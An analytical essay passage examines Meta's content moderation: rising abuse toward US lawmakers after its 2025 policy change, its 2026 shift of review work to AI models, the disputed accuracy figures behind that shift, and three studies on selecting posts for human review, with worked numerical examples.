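Some groups may have experienced much larger changes than average. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside report on abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the policy change. Comments containing targeted hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and those containing bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Direct threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900.

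A large increase in abuse of one group can be consistent with the small changes in prevalence that Meta reports. Suppose comments on lawmakers' pages account for 1% of all views, and the abusive share of those views rises from 0.3% to 0.75%. Abuse there has become two and a half times as common, but its share of all views has risen by only 0.0045 percentage points, which is less than the width of the ranges Meta publishes.

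The outside figures also have limits. They are counts, so they would rise if lawmakers received more comments overall, and politics may have become more hostile for reasons unrelated to Meta. A comparison with similar pages on a platform that did not change its policy would help separate these effects. Even without that comparison, the size of the increase is a reason for Meta to measure prevalence separately for people who often receive threats.

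Relying on user reports also makes abuse harder to measure, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to complain as well as on how much abuse they receive. A lawmaker's staff may report every threat, while a teenager may be too ashamed to report bullying. Meta says it still proactively hides bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers, which is a sensible exception based on who might see the post, but the measurement problem remains for other groups.

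### Replacing reviewers with AI in 2026

In 2025, Meta began using large language models to remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This raises the share of violations among the posts that reviewers see. If 100 of 1,000 queued posts are violations and a model removes 500 harmless ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but Meta would still need to audit a random sample of the posts that the model cleared.

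Meta (2026) went much further in March, announcing that it would shift more moderation to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said AI would replace existing methods only where AI had consistently done better. Meta reported that AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In another test, AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta did not give sample sizes for these tests or explain how it had identified the correct answers.

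People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. This is a category rule based on the consequences of an action. It protects users from some of the most harmful mistakes, but a wrongly removed post can also do serious harm, as the hospital video shows.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta plans for AI to handle more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year. If people did half of the work for those formats in June, their share would fall by more than four fifths.

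Some employees thought the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which Meta staff told *The Guardian* in November that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

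Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. Suppose people make 1,000 removals, of which 910 are correct and 90 are mistakes. At Meta's rates, AI would make 1,001 correct removals and about 78 mistakes. About 93% of its removals would be correct, compared with 91% for people, which would be a useful but modest improvement.

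Both Meta and its employees could be right. Suppose human moderators make 900 mistakes in widely used languages and 100 in all others. If AI reduces the first number by 20%, to 720, but increases the second by 50%, to 150, the total falls by 13%, to 870. Staff who handle complaints in the less common languages would see moderation get much worse, even though the total number of mistakes fell. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing its results by language and type of violation.

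The employees' accounts can't show how common the problem is, because staff mostly hear about decisions that went wrong. Meta's figures compare AI with people, but the company chose the tests and reported only an average. Neither source shows whether the cases that still reach a person are the ones where human review would prevent the most harm.

The Oversight Board, which has had confidential access to the new system, is also studying the question. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), an announcement from October, the Board welcomes the possibility of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data, but warns of bias, invented claims and poor performance in a crisis. It asks for advice on topics including how platforms should route content and when they should escalate it to people.

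### Three numerical studies

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 measured the gains from better ways of choosing posts for review, but none compared a category rule with a score rule on the same posts. The studies used older models than platforms use now, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest.

In 2021 Eugene Yang, David Lewis and Ophir Frieder adapted technology-assisted review, a method lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections, to content moderation. Reviewers label a batch of posts, a model learns from the labels and selects the next batch, and this repeats until the reviewers have probably found enough of the violations. In simulations with two public datasets, from Wikipedia discussions and the question-and-answer site ASKfm, the method reduced moderation costs by 20% to 55%, depending on the conditions.

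The method works well when the aim is to find most violations in a fixed collection and each violation counts equally. It could miss the few most harmful violations and still meet its target. For example, if 5 of 100 violations are death threats, a search that finds 80 of the 100 might miss all five. A platform could instead set a separate target for each category that has enough labelled examples.

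In the study closest to real operations, Vashist Avadhanula and colleagues from Meta described in 2022 how the company combined many risk models, some written by hand and some learned from data, into one ranking for human review. The models' scores were not directly comparable, and a model could become less reliable as the kinds of violation changed. The system therefore used a contextual bandit, a learning method that adjusts its choices based on results and sometimes tries options it has less data on. The system gave more influence to the models that were finding real violations, as judged by reviewers.

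This approach increased Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. The result supports keeping scores calibrated as conditions change. Trying less familiar options also helps, because platforms get labels only for posts they review. The result can't show how much the hand-written rules contributed compared with the learned scores, or whether fixed categories would have done as well. Meta's measure may also have underweighted some kinds of harm.

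Also in 2021, Ian Kivlichan and three colleagues at Google tested two ways of using a model's output to choose comments for review. The common method sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The alternative sent those the model was least certain about, and it consistently did better when moderators could check only a limited number.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 comments a 95% chance of being toxic and another 100 a 50% chance. If it hides the first group, it makes about 5 mistakes. It makes about 50 in the second group whether it hides those comments or leaves them up. Moderators who checked the second group could therefore correct about ten times as many errors as those who checked the first.

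The study assumed that moderators were always right, so its results are an upper limit on what review could achieve. It also measured how many decisions were correct, not how much harm the errors did. In the example, checking the first group would be better if a mistake there did more than ten times as much harm as one in the second. That could easily be true if the platform reported users in the first group to the police but only hid comments in the second.
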